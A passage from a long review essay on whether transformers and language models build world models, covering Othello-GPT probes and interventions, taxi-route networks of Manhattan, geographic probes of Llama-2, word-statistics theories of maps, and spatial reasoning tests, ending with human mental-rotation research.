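A simpler detector, which needs no labelled examples, measures how much the activations change from one move to the next and flags a move if the change is unusually small. Given one illegal and one legal move, it ranks the illegal one as more suspicious 68% of the time. Applying it to features found by a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into simpler parts, raises this to 75%. On the raw activations, it does best on moves that trap nothing, at about 76%. This would make sense if the network keeps a board, since a move that traps nothing flips nothing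 and leaves less to update, but Cao and colleagues show only a correlation.

They didn't remove any neurons, and they leave causal claims to future work, so their study doesn't show how much of the network's behaviour follows from rules. It does compare pairs of legal moves in the same position, where one move flips a certain disc and the other doesn't. Across 1,000 such pairs, the board probe's reading of that disc differed by about 14 in log-odds, enough to go from near-certain "mine" to near-certain "yours". The network therefore usually gets single flips right, whatever mixture of rules it uses to update the board.

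### A board between two sets of rules

Nanda describes a world model as a form of modularity, in which many early circuits compute one board and many later circuits use it. Alternatively, the model could have many separate rules that each work directly from the past moves, and the board that probes find would be only the sum of those rules' side effects.

The rules that Lin and colleagues found fit the single-board picture surprisingly well. The rule about A4 ends by updating three squares, which requires a shared record to update, and the pattern neurons respond to what is on the squares. In a footnote, they report that the network mostly finishes computing the board around layer 5 and chooses moves in the last two layers, though there is no sharp boundary between the two stages. "Heuristics" describes how the network computes and reads the board, so the network can still use a single board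 between those steps.

Baldwin's replacements are the best evidence that the model uses one board. Numbers generated from a probe's readings alone were enough to run the rest of the network, which should not have been possible if each rule had its own copy of the relevant squares. Baldwin also changed whose turn it was by altering the activations after layer 1. The middle layers then rebuilt the board from the other player's point of view, though they got some discs wrong and the predictions included two illegal moves.

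Chawla and colleagues report that, in a network trained on two versions of the game, a probe trained on one version could edit the network's representation of the board in the other about as well as that version's own probe. A representation specific to one version's rules should not transfer this well.

Othello-GPT's rules look less spatial than its representation of the board. A person who understands Othello applies the same idea of a line everywhere. Othello-GPT seems to have separate neurons for separate squares and directions, much as the system with arbitrary labels on the 3 by 3 board needed a list of neighbouring pairs. Nobody has shown that these neurons use the similarity between the codes for nearby squares. So the network may represent the squares in a partly map-like way but store the relations that decide its moves in something closer to a list, as a symbolic substitute would.

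The network's architecture could explain why it appears to use many local rules, without settling whether it uses one board. Working out a position move by move takes up to 60 steps, and Othello-GPT has eight layers, so it has to do most of the computation in parallel. One commenter on the post by Lin and colleagues points out that even an ordinary program for finding legal moves, once compiled, becomes a long series of local checks. If those checks ran in parallel, they could easily look like many unrelated rules. The commenter suggests calling the rules an algorithm if a short description can generate them all.

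By that standard, the 960 patterns form an algorithm, since one sentence of the Othello rules generates them all. But training had to produce a separate detector for each place, and practice with a diagonal that ends at G3 may not have helped with one that ends at H3. If it didn't, the network's mistakes should cluster on patterns that were rare in its training games, unlike those of a network that computed lines from coordinates.

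### A test on one disc

We could test whether the network uses one board or many local rules by changing a single square in its representation and checking everything that depends on that square. E4 is a good choice because, by a count of the lines through it, it appears as a trapped disc or an end disc in 100 of the 960 patterns. If the network has one board, changing E4 at layer 4 should change the response of every pattern neuron that covers one of these 100 patterns, in any position where E4's colour determines whether the pattern is present. If it has many local rules, some of these neurons would change their response, while others would respond as if E4 still had its old colour.

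Existing edits come close to this test but don't settle the question. Nanda and colleagues' low error rate shows that nearly all the relevant moves change together, but they edited at every layer, which could also have overwritten many separate copies. Single-layer edits avoid that problem. On the moves whose legality changed, Brodjian and colleagues' index of +0.82 means the prediction was about ten times closer to the edited board than to the original. But that index is an average, so a few rules could still have failed to respond. The test would need to keep the strength of the edit fixed and report a separate result for each pattern.

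One of Baldwin's failed edits suggests what a positive result would look like. Baldwin flipped a disc on A1 in a position where this should not have changed the legal moves, but the network gave B4, a legal move, a low probability. The directions for A1 and B2 overlap, so the edit had also flipped B2 on the internal board, which made B4 illegal there. The network's prediction was therefore correct for the board the edit had produced.

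A stricter test would check whether the changed disc is still there on the next turn and whether it takes part in later flips. Othello-GPT would almost certainly fail this test. The network processes each new move from the first layer up, and a change made at layer 4 on the previous turn becomes visible only at layer 5, when the new board is nearly finished. It rebuilds the board from the list of moves every turn, whereas a physical board stays as it is between turns. Brodjian and colleagues could make an edit last only by also rewriting the history.

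Other networks do carry their state forward. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, studied a model that was trained on random taxi routes through Manhattan and keeps a running estimate of the taxi's position. They inserted the model's internal code for one intersection, gave the model a turn, and checked which intersection's code grew most. It was the correct next intersection for 76.6% of the streets they tested.

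## How models behave when the task or the map changes

Finding another way to work when the usual road is closed takes knowledge of the town, not just a memorised list of turns. Edward Tolman reasoned similarly when he took his rats' shortcuts as evidence that they had a "cognitive map" of the maze. Researchers now run similar tests on neural networks by blocking a route, enlarging the map or setting a new task, and seeing what the network can still do.

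### Taxi rides through Manhattan

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained transformers on written directions for taxi rides. Each text gives the starting point, the destination and a series of compass directions, one per street. The transformers never received the street map, which has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. One learned from shortest routes, one from shortest routes with the street lengths varied to imitate traffic, and one from random walks.

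All three networks did well on the usual tests. Nearly 100% of their top predictions were legal turns, and a linear probe identified the current intersection in 91% to 99% of cases. The network trained on shortest routes found the shortest route for 97% of new pairs of start and destination.

Vafa and colleagues argue that such tests are too easy, and use a variant of the game Connect-4 to explain why. In a smaller version, players take turns dropping a disc into column A or column B, and each column holds three discs. A program that picks a column at random and keeps no record of the board still plays legally until a column is full. With seven columns and 1,000 rows, it would choose a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

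They therefore look at longer continuations, in two tests:

| Test | Example | Correct behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Compression: do histories that reach the same state get the same continuations? | "AB" and "BA" both leave one disc in each column | Accept the same continuations after both |
| Distinction: do different states get different continuations? | "AB" and "AA" leave different positions | Accept the continuation "AA" after "AB", but reject it after "AA", where column A has room for only one more disc |

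The random program passes the first test perfectly, because it treats all histories alike, and fails the second for the same reason.

A network accepts a continuation if it gives every move in it a probability above 1%. For the compression test, the researchers sample 30 continuations after one history and check whether the network also accepts them after the other. The pair of histories fails if the network rejects even one move. The distinction test measures recall, the share of the real differences that the network reproduces, and precision, the share of the network's differences that are real. In the example, six minimal continuations are legal after "AB" but not after "AA" (AA, ABA, BAA, ABBA, BABA and BBAA), so a network that reproduces three of them has a recall of 50%.

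| Training data | Compression | Distinction, precision | Distinction, recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi, shortest routes | 10% | 35% | 20% |
| Taxi, routes with traffic | 5% | 37% | 24% |
| Taxi, random walks | 50% | 99% | 100% |
| Othello, championship games | 0% | 65% | 27% |
| Othello, random games | 98% | 99% | 100% |

The last row is Othello-GPT, which passes almost perfectly. The version trained on championship games fails, even though its top predictions are usually legal.

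The detour test gave similar results. At each step, the researchers had a set probability of replacing the network's choice with the legal move it rated least likely. They then counted the routes or games that were still valid at the end.

| Probability of a detour at each step | 0% | 1% | 10% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi, shortest routes | 99% | 66% | 6% | 0% |
| Taxi, random walks | 99% | 100% | 100% | 93% |
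| Othello, championship games | 100% | 70% | 1% | 0% |
| Othello, random games | 100% | 98% | 99% | 97% |

At a probability of 75%, even the taxi network trained on random walks fell to 51%. Random training data clearly helped, though there was also far more of it, with 91 million random walks against 2.9 million shortest routes. Quantity can't be the whole explanation, because the network trained on 31 million routes with traffic did no better than the one trained on 2.9 million shortest routes.

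Vafa and colleagues also drew the street map implied by each taxi network's routes. Their algorithm kept the intersections in their real places and added a false street only when a route could not follow the real ones. The map for the random-walk network contained streets that ran in impossible directions and passed over other streets. When they added random errors to correct routes at the same rate as the network's errors, the map was much cleaner. They concluded that the networks were very far from recovering the street map of New York.

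### A good map, badly read

That conclusion no longer holds for the random-walk network. Part of the problem was too little training. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025), Teoh, Tomar and colleagues trained networks on the same random walks for six passes instead of one, because performance was still improving after the first. With random detours at 75% of steps, 85% of routes were valid, compared with 74% in the original study. The figure rose to 95% when they also trained the network to predict its own next internal state.

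Beckmann and colleagues examined the internal representations of the original random-walk network. They could decode 99.6% of the intersections reliably, and for 99.4% the network's code for the intersection yielded exactly the right set of legal turns. When they changed the encoded position to another intersection near the destination, the network usually chose the correct turn from there. So the network has an accurate map and uses it, but it makes mistakes when it loses track of its position.

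The network loses track of the taxi's position because the codes for more than 4,500 intersections share a small part of the activation space and overlap. If the code for the true position becomes weak, another intersection's code can override it, and the network may choose a turn that is legal only at that other intersection. This happens mostly when the taxi is at least 60 turns into a ride and still at least 20 from its destination. Such cases make up 0.1% of the training data and 5.4% of the test data, but account for 57% of the illegal moves. The map-drawing algorithm would record each of these errors as a permanent false street, which probably explains many of the flyovers.

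When the researchers then strengthened the network's encoding of its true position after every turn, the share of rides with an illegal move fell from 8.5% to 2.7%. Success under detours rose only from 63% to 72%. Losing track of its position may not be the network's only problem with detours, or the intervention may have been too crude.

Their results also cast doubt on the compression test. The network had the right intersection at the end of both histories in all 146 pairs, including the 94 that failed the test. When they kept the histories fixed and moved only the destination, 98% of pairs passed when the destination was up to four turns away, but only 17% passed when it was more than 60 turns away. A typical continuation in the distant group had 85 turns, so to pass, the network had to give each of about 2,550 turns (30 × 85) a probability of at least 1%. A low score can therefore reflect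 long, unfamiliar rides more than errors about the starting state. Balogh and Jelasity designed their test for chess networks to avoid such thresholds, which they consider too sensitive.

For the networks trained on shortest routes, the older verdict looks safer. Beckmann and colleagues could reliably decode only 13% of intersections from one network and 17% from the other. These figures are hard to reconcile with the 91% and 92% that Vafa and colleagues' probes reached on the same kinds of network. Beckmann and colleagues compared activations with averages from up to 100 examples per intersection, while the earlier probes learned weights, so some information about position may be present in a form that the averages miss. But the networks don't seem able to use it, since they also fail nearly all detours.

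### Which situations a network treats as alike

A network may predict well on its original task but fail to apply what it has learned to another. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tests this by fine-tuning a network on a very small new task and checking how it generalises. In the two-column game, we could give every position a random label, 0 or 1, and teach the network that the label after "AB" is 1. If it treats "AB" and "BA" as the same position, it should also answer 1 after "BA". It should not consistently give the same answers for different positions. The researchers repeat this with 100 small datasets and score both properties, with 1 as a perfect score.

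A transformer trained on simulated orbits predicted planets' positions almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999. Researchers then fine-tuned it to predict the gravitational force on each planet and searched for a formula that fitted its predictions. Newton's law says that the force is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance. The transformer's predictions fitted a different formula in each sample of solar systems, and none made physical sense. One formula was the cosine of the cosine of a multiple of one mass and did not include distance.

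*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced much of this failure to the way the network received positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals, each with its own token. At the start of training, neighbouring intervals had unrelated random codes, much like the arbitrary labels of Code A on the 3 by 3 board. Training arranged the codes only roughly in order. The best linear reading of the coordinates had an R² of 0.86, and points on a circular orbit came out as four fuzzy clouds, so the network lacked the accurate distances it needed to compute a force that depends on distance.

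Liu and colleagues then gave networks the coordinates as plain numbers and added noise during training to keep errors from building up. What the networks learned depended on how many past positions they were given. With only the last two, the force could be read linearly from the network with an R² of about 0.999. With 100, the R² for the force fell to about 0.9, but the size and shape of the orbit's ellipse could be read at 0.998. The second kind of network seems to use Kepler's description of orbits as ellipses rather than Newton's law of force. It also predicted more accurately over long periods. It would fail a test for Newton's model, although it has a good model of a different sort. Liu and colleagues used probes and a fixed central mass and did not repeat the fine-tuning test, so we don't know whether their networks would pass it.

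A transformer trained on Othello games did worse on the fine-tuning test than the 2024 scores would suggest. It scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike, compared with 0.71 for an untrained transformer. For treating different boards differently, it scored 0.62, well below the untrained transformer's 0.84.

Vafa and colleagues suspected that the networks were grouping boards by their legal next moves. In the two-column game, "AB" and "AA" would fall into one group, since both columns are open after either. They found support for this in all five kinds of network they tested, which gave more similar answers to different boards if those boards allowed the same moves. When they fine-tuned networks to report the whole board, the reported board was often wrong but still had the right legal moves.

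This doesn't overturn the evidence that Othello-GPT tracks the whole board. The 2025 networks were newly trained, and their top predictions were legal only about 90% of the time, compared with 99.99% for Othello-GPT. The scoring also penalizes networks that encode a board square by square. Such a network will have similar activations for two boards that differ by one disc, so it will tend to give them the same answer, which the test counts as an error. Still, networks with better scores learned new tasks more easily, such as judging which player has more discs, so the test is a useful measure of how readily a network builds on the board when it learns something new.

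Grouping by legal moves is also compatible with a full map. Beckmann and colleagues found that the taxi network has similar codes for intersections with the same legal turns, but the codes differ enough to identify each intersection. During training, the groups appeared before the distinctions between individual intersections. The grouping helps because a network that mistakes one intersection for another in the same group will still make a legal turn.

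### Larger grids and mazes

*Cognitive Maps in Language Models* (Baumgartner, Burgess and colleagues, 2025) also shows the effect of training data. The researchers trained small transformers on walks through 4 by 4 grids. Every grid had new random names for its squares, so a network had to work out the layout from the walk. One network learned to continue random walks, and another to give the shortest path between two squares.

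On 5 by 5 grids, the random-walk network still predicted the next step correctly 98.3% of the time. The shortest-path network was perfect on its own task but found only 3.6% of the paths from one edge of the larger grid to the opposite edge. Those paths need four moves in the same direction, one more than a 4 by 4 grid allows. After further training with random walks as input, it found 78% of them. The comparison isn't quite fair, since planning a whole path is harder than predicting one step. But the networks also differed internally. From layer 8 on, the random-walk network no longer depended on the earlier direction words, because it had already converted them into a position, while the shortest-path networks depended on them in every layer.

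Tests of general-purpose language models are harder to interpret, and newer models have since replaced the ones tested. *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gave models the same mazes as a list of connected cells and as a grid of characters. On small mazes, Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 80% to 86% from the list but only 16% to 34% from the grid. A person would surely find the grid easier. In *MazeEval* (2025), models rarely hit walls, and every failure came from returning to the same cell ten times or more.

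Later models may well do better on all of these, but a high score would not show that they plan spatially. According to *From Pixels to BFS* (2026), models given a picture of a maze convert it into a grid of tokens and try paths step by step in text. They can reach high accuracy this way, but tend to give up when a path is too long to write out.

### Completeness and format

An incoherent map is evidence against a complete internal model, but it is little evidence about whether the model's representation is spatial or symbolic. An exact symbolic substitute, such as a satnav's list of links between numbered intersections, would pass every detour test, while anyone relying on a tourist's hand-drawn map would soon take a wrong turn. Passing a detour test is also little evidence of a spatial format. Othello-GPT handles detours almost perfectly, even though it seems to find legal moves with many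 separate local rules.

Some kinds of transfer do give evidence about the format of a model's spatial representation. Suppose a network walks north, east and south through a new grid and must name the square to the west. If it has never walked that last link, it can't find the answer in a list of the links it has used, but it can use coordinates to work out that the square is where it started. Baumgartner and colleagues' random-walk network completed such loops, and the researchers could read each square's coordinates from its activations with an R² of about 0.93.

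The taxi network offers evidence of both formats. Beckmann and colleagues could predict an intersection's latitude and longitude from its code with an R² of 0.99, compared with about 0.5 for an untrained network, but they did not show that the network uses these coordinates. The network does use an angle, encoded in its activations, that points from the taxi towards the destination. When the researchers set this angle themselves, the taxi headed roughly in the direction they had chosen. When they removed it, more than 99% of turns were still legal, but the taxi reached distant destinations only 23% of the time instead of 94%. Legal turns depend on the intersection codes, which cluster much more by available turns than by location.

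The network's mistakes could show how much location matters to those codes. Among intersections with the same legal turns, the closest pairs on the map have somewhat more similar codes than the most distant pairs (0.29 against 0.21). If that similarity affects behaviour, the network should confuse the true intersection with a nearby one more often than with a distant one that has the same legal turns. If the codes were arbitrary, distance would not affect how often the network confuses two intersections.

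## Places and layouts in language models trained on text

The taxi network learned about Manhattan from routes alone. A general language model learns from books, news and web pages, most of which mention places only in passing, yet its activations also contain something like a map.

### Coordinates from place names

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, tried to extract "an actual map of the world" from Llama-2, a family of language models from Meta. They gathered the names of about 40,000 places around the world, 30,000 in the United States and 20,000 in New York City, including lakes, cities, schools and bridges. They ran each name through the model, saved the activations at its last token, and trained a linear probe to predict the place's latitude and longitude from them. With the largest model, which has 70 billion weights, the probe explained 91% of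 the variation in coordinates for places around the world that it hadn't been trained on. Nonlinear probes did only slightly better.

The map might still have come from the probe. Suppose the model records only which country each place is in, using an unrelated direction for each country. The probe could learn to add Japan's latitude whenever the direction for Japan is active, and do the same for every other country. The probe would then put each place at the centre of its country, which is enough for a high score. But nothing in the model would indicate that Japan is closer to Korea than to Chile.

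Gurnee and Tegmark therefore trained probes without any places from a given country, US state or New York borough, then tested them on places in that area. For each test place, they measured error as the share of other places whose predicted positions were closer to its true location than its own predicted position was. Random predictions give an error of 0.5.

| Llama-2, 70 billion weights | Region included in training | Region left out |
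|---|---|---|
| World, by country | 0.071 | 0.164 |
| United States, by state | 0.121 | 0.188 |
| New York, by borough | 0.262 | 0.433 |

Random prediction is too easy a baseline to beat, though. Even if the model had only country labels, the probe could put a missing country's places in the middle of the map, which would give an error of about 0.3 on a round map with evenly spread places. The results for countries and states are better than this, but the result for boroughs is worse.

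When the probes were tested on countries left out of their training data, they mostly placed them in the correct relative position but gave the wrong coordinates. The same pattern could appear if the model only represented which larger region a place belongs to, such as East Asia. Gurnee and Tegmark acknowledge this and call the result weak evidence that the model has learned more than that.

They also found single neurons whose values vary with a place's location or an event's date. When they held one date neuron at a fixed value, the model changed the decade it predicted for a song, a film and a book. This shows that the model uses dates, but is only indirect evidence for the map.

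### How much the names give away

Some names reveal where a place is. For example, "Iowa's Dallas County", from the world dataset, includes the state. To measure this effect, Garg trained predictors on only the sequences of two to four characters in each name. These predictors' scores serve as a baseline for the published probes.

| Places | Spelling floor | Probe, 7 billion weights | Probe, 70 billion weights | Share of headroom recovered |
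|---|---|---|---|---|
| World | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 70% and 77% |
| United States | 0.46 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 63% and 75% |
| New York | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.36 | −17% and 4% |

The claims about the world and the United States still hold. Spelling accounts for half to two thirds of the raw scores, but the probes recover most of what spelling doesn't explain, so the model must have learned where many of these places are.

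The scores do not support the claim about New York, because the smaller model's is below the floor and the larger model's is within the floor's margin of error (0.29 to 0.37). Gurnee and Tegmark had suggested that large enough models could eventually form detailed maps of single cities, partly because the largest model had its biggest relative advantage on New York. But that model may just have made better use of the borough names and numbers in the strings.

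A baseline based on spelling accounts only for what a place's name itself reveals. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) uses a more demanding baseline of static word vectors, which are fixed lists of numbers, one list per word, that an algorithm derives from the words that tend to appear nearby. It reports that these vectors also predict coordinates on Gurnee and Tegmark's data. Language models do better, but where the source of their advantage could be examined, it came mostly from putting places in the right country. A map should get the order of places within a country right, and language models gained little there.

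Part of the remaining advantage comes from identifying which place a name refers to. Vectors for Wikipedia entries, which are separate for places that share a name, matched Pythia-2.8B, one of the smaller models that Gurnee and Tegmark tested. So the activations contain geographical information, but a model could have acquired much of it by learning which words appear together.

### A map from counts of mentions

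The idea that word counts contain geographic information predates today's language models. In *Language encodes geographical information*, Louwerse and Zwaan (2009) measured how similar the contexts of the names of the 50 largest US cities were in newspaper articles. They then arranged the cities using multidimensional scaling, which places similar items close together. The resulting positions correlated with the cities' real longitudes and latitudes. Counting how often two cities appeared together also worked, and the estimates resembled those of human participants.

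An example with four cities shows how this can happen. Seattle and San Diego are on the west coast of the United States, and Boston and Miami are on the east coast. Suppose that each pair of cities would appear together in 60 passages of a newspaper collection if writers mentioned cities independently of one another. In the invented counts below, cities that are closer together share more passages. The first row is for passages that mention the same city twice.

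| Pair | Shared passages | Association | Distance between vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| A city with itself | 420 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Seattle–San Diego, Boston–Miami | 180 | 1 | 1 |
| Seattle–Boston, San Diego–Miami | 100 | 0.5 | 1.41 |
| Seattle–Miami, San Diego–Boston | 60 | 0 | 1.73 |

The association compares the actual count with the expected one:

association = (actual − expected) / average of actual and expected

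For Seattle and San Diego, this is (180 − 60) / 120 = 1. Common algorithms for word vectors choose the vectors so that the dot product of any two is close to the association between the words. The distances follow from that:

distance² = 1.5 + 1.5 − 2 × association

A rectangle with sides of 1 and 1.41 has diagonals of 1.73, because the squares of the sides, 1 and 2, add up to 3. The four vectors are therefore the corners of a rectangle. Seattle and San Diego share one short side, and Boston and Miami share the other. Once we subtract the vectors' average, two numbers per city describe the rectangle exactly. If we could keep only one number per city, the best one would separate west from east, since the cities differ most in that direction, so compression keeps the broad layout and loses detail first.

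However, the distances don't show which side of the rectangle is north, because we could turn it over, swapping north and south, without changing any of them. *Spatial representations without spatial computations* (2022) points out the same limitation in the original study, where the text alone was not enough to tell latitude from longitude or which end was north. Gurnee and Tegmark's probes avoid this problem because their training data include the true coordinates.

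### Why the counts have a layout

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, turned this intuition into a theory. They assume that how strongly two words are associated depends only on how far apart they are on some underlying scale, such as the calendar or a map. January and February, for example, should be associated about as strongly as November and December. They then prove that each main axis of the word vectors is a wave along that scale, with the slowest waves first. For month number m, the first two numbers are, up to a common factor,

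cos(2πm/12) and sin(2πm/12)

which puts the 12 months on a circle in the right order. On a map, the slowest waves rise or fall gradually from one side to the other, much like the east–west number in the four-city example. A linear probe can combine a few of them into a good estimate of the coordinates, and adding faster waves makes the estimate more precise.

Karkada and colleagues tested this on the 48 contiguous US states. They calculated the patterns expected if association depended only on distance, and found similar patterns in word vectors and in Gemma 2 2B, a small Google language model. The comparison is qualitative, since states are unevenly spaced and the researchers chose the two parameters of their mathematical model by eye. In real text, association also sometimes depends on more than distance in space or time. For example, the curve formed by the vectors for historical years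 has kinks at the two world wars, because so many Wikipedia articles discuss those years.

The layout doesn't require the words to appear together. When Karkada and colleagues erased the associations between months, the months still formed a circle. Each month's associations with seasonal words such as "ski" and "beach" were enough to place it. The researchers expect the same to hold for geography. If so, we could delete every passage that mentions two of our four cities, and Seattle and San Diego would still end up close together because both are associated with words such as "Pacific".

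Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026), in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, extended the theory to other symmetries and tested it on stars and music. Word counts from four old astronomy books, totalling only 131,000 tokens, placed celestial objects in roughly the right parts of the sky. The average cosine similarity between estimated and true positions was 0.55, where 1 would be perfect. Counts of neighbouring chords in Bach's chorales placed the major and minor chords on interleaved circles, almost exactly as the theory predicts. Chords have no location, so the process that produces maps of places also produces orderly layouts of things that aren't in space.

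### Whether word counts explain the map away

I think a language model can have a spatial representation even if it comes from word statistics, because a code that mirrors the layout of places is spatial however it arose. Similarly, a map drawn from a table of pairwise distances is still a map. Word co-occurrence counts resemble a map because people travel and trade more with nearby places, and write about them together. The co-occurrence theory therefore explains how a model could learn a spatial format from text.

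A map of places can be decoded from static word vectors, even though they perform no computation about space. Decoding a map from a language model is therefore not evidence that the model plans routes or reasons about distance.

The map may also reflect how closely places are related in people's writing, which isn't quite the same as distance. New York and London are far apart, but writers often mention them together. A good test would compare equally distant pairs of towns, some within one country and others separated by a border that few people cross. If the codes for the cross-border pairs were much less similar, the model would have a map of human connections that only approximates the geographical one. The finding that language models mainly gain by getting the country right gives some support to this possibility.

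A layout learned from text also doesn't establish that the place names refer to real places. *Representing Spatial Structure Through Maps and Language* (2012) found that the text of *The Lord of the Rings* encodes the spatial structure of Middle Earth, which doesn't exist. A model could learn that layout just as well as the layout of the United States. The name "Boston" must therefore be tied to a real city by something else, such as the causal chain through human writers that Coelho Mollo and Millière propose.

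### A grid built within one prompt

All these layouts come from training. In *ICLR*, short for "in-context learning of representations", Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked whether a single prompt could create a new one. They placed 16 unrelated words, such as "apple", "bird" and "sand", at random on a 4 by 4 grid. They took a random walk across it and gave the resulting list of words to Llama-3.1-8B without mentioning a grid. They then averaged the model's activations for each word and plotted the averages along the two axes of greatest variation. With a short prompt, the plot had no clear order, but with a long one, the words formed the grid.

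The researchers measured this with a quantity called Dirichlet energy:

energy = Σ |h_i − h_j|², summed over neighbouring words i and j

Here h_i is the average activation for word i, so the energy is low when neighbours have similar average activations. The energy fell as the prompt grew and reached its lowest point shortly before the model became much better at naming a valid next word. It would also fall if every word had the same average activation, but the plots show that they differed. Park and colleagues prove that if the average activations have the lowest energy possible without all being the same, plotting them on their two main axes produces a standard drawing of the network of links. They suggest that the model does something like searching for the lowest energy.

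Another experiment used a ring with the days of the week in scrambled order. The two main axes still showed the days in their usual order, and the new ring appeared on the third and fourth axes. But given enough context, the model's predictions followed the new order. So the most prominent layout in a plot may not be the one that determines the model's output.

A much simpler process might explain the predictions. The model could look for earlier occurrences of the current word and copy whatever came next. Park and colleagues considered a version of this in which the model answers correctly once it has seen a word before. If each of n words is equally likely at every step, the chance that a given word has appeared in a prompt of l words is

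1 − ((n − 1) / n)^l

With 25 words, this is already 87% after 50 steps. The model's accuracy rose slowly at first and then quickly, which matched neither this curve nor one that required two earlier sightings.

That result rules out only perfect copying after one or two sightings. *Belief or Circuitry?* (2026) recounts that Andy Arditi found attention heads in the same model that copy what followed earlier occurrences of the current token. Arditi argued that these heads fully explain the jump in accuracy by gathering local transitions, without any inference about the grid as a whole.

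Local transitions could even produce the picture of the grid. Suppose the 16 words start with perpendicular codes, like Code A on the 3 by 3 board, and the network adds the codes of a word's neighbours to its own. Away from the edges, the new codes of two adjacent or diagonally adjacent words then share two of the original codes. Words two steps apart in a straight line share one, and words further apart share none. The addition has turned a list of links into a partly spatial code, much as shared mentions give nearby cities similar vectors.

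It is more useful, then, to ask whether the model can use the grid for anything besides predicting the next word. Park and colleagues found in a preliminary test that changing the activations along the main axes affected the predictions. But *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) reports that models often form such layouts and then fail to use them flexibly.

### Directions, colours and rotated worlds

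In 2022, Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick tested whether models could connect a layout learned from text to a new one. They drew small worlds out of text characters, with the position of a special character illustrating a word such as "left" or "northeast". According to Coelho Mollo and Millière, the models saw examples for some of the words and then had to apply others in new worlds. Only the largest model, GPT-3, could do this.

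GPT-3 might have memorised from its training text that north is usually at the top, so Patel and Pavlick also rotated the worlds. A quarter turn moves every direction word from its usual position but keeps the relations among them, so north is still opposite south. GPT-3 could also generalise to rotated worlds, which memorised positions cannot explain.

Their experiment with colours had the same design. *Representation in large language models* (2025) reports that the model saw 60 pairs of colour names and RGB codes (the amounts of red, green and blue) from one part of the spectrum, then had to name colours from another part. In the control condition, each code had its ordinary name. In the rotated condition, the researchers systematically reassigned the codes while preserving the relations among the colours. The correct name was among the model's top three answers 36% of the time in both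 conditions, whereas a lookup table of memorised codes should have failed in the rotated one. Still, 36% is modest, and it would help to know how often always guessing three common colour names would succeed.

The model learned from text how direction words relate to one another. The researchers' examples in the prompt then showed it how to orient those relations. The four-city map lacked this orientation.

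In a later, harder test, *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) gave models descriptions with compass directions and asked for the coordinates of objects, under the usual axes and under swapped, rotated or scrambled ones. A model with a robust representation of the layout should handle all of these axes. Across the paper's tasks as a whole, models did clearly worse when the usual conventions changed.

*Do LLMs Build World Models From Text?* (2026) shows how much such scores can depend on the language of the task. When GPT-4o, by then an old model, had to answer directly, it passed 1.9% of rotation tasks in English, none in Spanish and 26.9% in Korean. A much smaller model passed all the rotation-checking tasks in Arabic and Thai but none in English, which looks more like giving the same answer every time than spatial skill.

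### Three kinds of spatial task

If a model had one general-purpose map, it should use the same internal features for different spatial tasks. *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025) proposes a simple version of such a map, in which "left", "above" and "in front" are three perpendicular directions in the activations and every other spatial relation is a combination of them.

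*From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (March 2026) gives reason to doubt that small models are so well organised. An, Yang and colleagues divided spatial reasoning into combining relations, tracking orientation and updating a position, and wrote tasks for each in English, Chinese and Arabic. They tested models with 7 to 8 billion weights on questions with four options, which the models had to answer with a single letter, without writing out any reasoning. The table shows the English results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model from Alibaba.

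| Task | Example | Accuracy | Best probe R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relations | B is left of A, C is behind B, D is behind C, E is right of D. Where is E relative to A? | 49% | 0.37 |
| Orientation | Face north. Turn right, left, around, right. Which way are you facing? | 28% | about 0 |
| Position | Start at (0, 0, 0). Move forward 3 units, move right 2 units, and so on. Where are you? | 62% | 0.40 |

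Guessing would give 25%, so the model could barely do the orientation task, and the probes did not detect the direction it should have been facing. For the other tasks, the probes did best in the middle layers and much worse near the output. (The paper's text gives 0.25 for the position task, while its table gives 0.40.) Llama-3-8B had similar probe scores but answered only 2% to 4% of the English questions correctly, which is far worse than guessing, so it probably failed to give its answers in the required form.

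An and colleagues then tested whether the model uses this information. They ran it on two versions of a position task that differed in one step, such as "move left" and "move right", and copied activations from one run into the other. The answers shifted towards the position in the version the activations came from, most strongly when they copied activations from layers 14 to 18. The model therefore uses the information in these layers, though this kind of test can't show what format that information takes.

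They also used a sparse autoencoder to find features that respond to spatial content, and switched off the most important ones. Accuracy fell by 14.5% on the position task and by 29% on the orientation task, while switching off unrelated features made almost no difference. The orientation figure is hard to interpret because accuracy on that task started at 28%. It could not have fallen by 29 percentage points, and a relative fall of 29% would leave the model below chance.

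The features for different tasks overlapped by only 12% to 18%. An and colleagues conclude that the models encode spatial information and use it, but in separate fragments that fade before the final layers. This is evidence against a single shared map in models of this size, but it is weak evidence about larger models or models that can write down intermediate steps.

Even the fragments may be less spatial than they seem. In the example about relations, the facts contain one "left", one "right" and two "behinds". The left and right cancel out, so E is behind A. One can find this by counting words, without working out where anything is. Counting doesn't always work, because some questions include irrelevant facts, but a predictor based on these counts would be a useful baseline for the probe.

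## How people blind from birth perform on spatial tasks

A language model can sometimes answer a question about left and right by counting words, so a correct answer is weak evidence about how the model represents space. Psychologists have the same problem with people, so they have measured response times as well as accuracy since the 1970s.

### The imagery debate

In 1971, Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler showed people pairs of drawings of shapes built from cubes and asked whether each pair showed the same shape or mirror images. Response times rose linearly with the angle between the two shapes, as if people turned one shape in their minds until it matched the other. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Rotation*, this result seemed to refute the behaviourist view that thought depends entirely on language.

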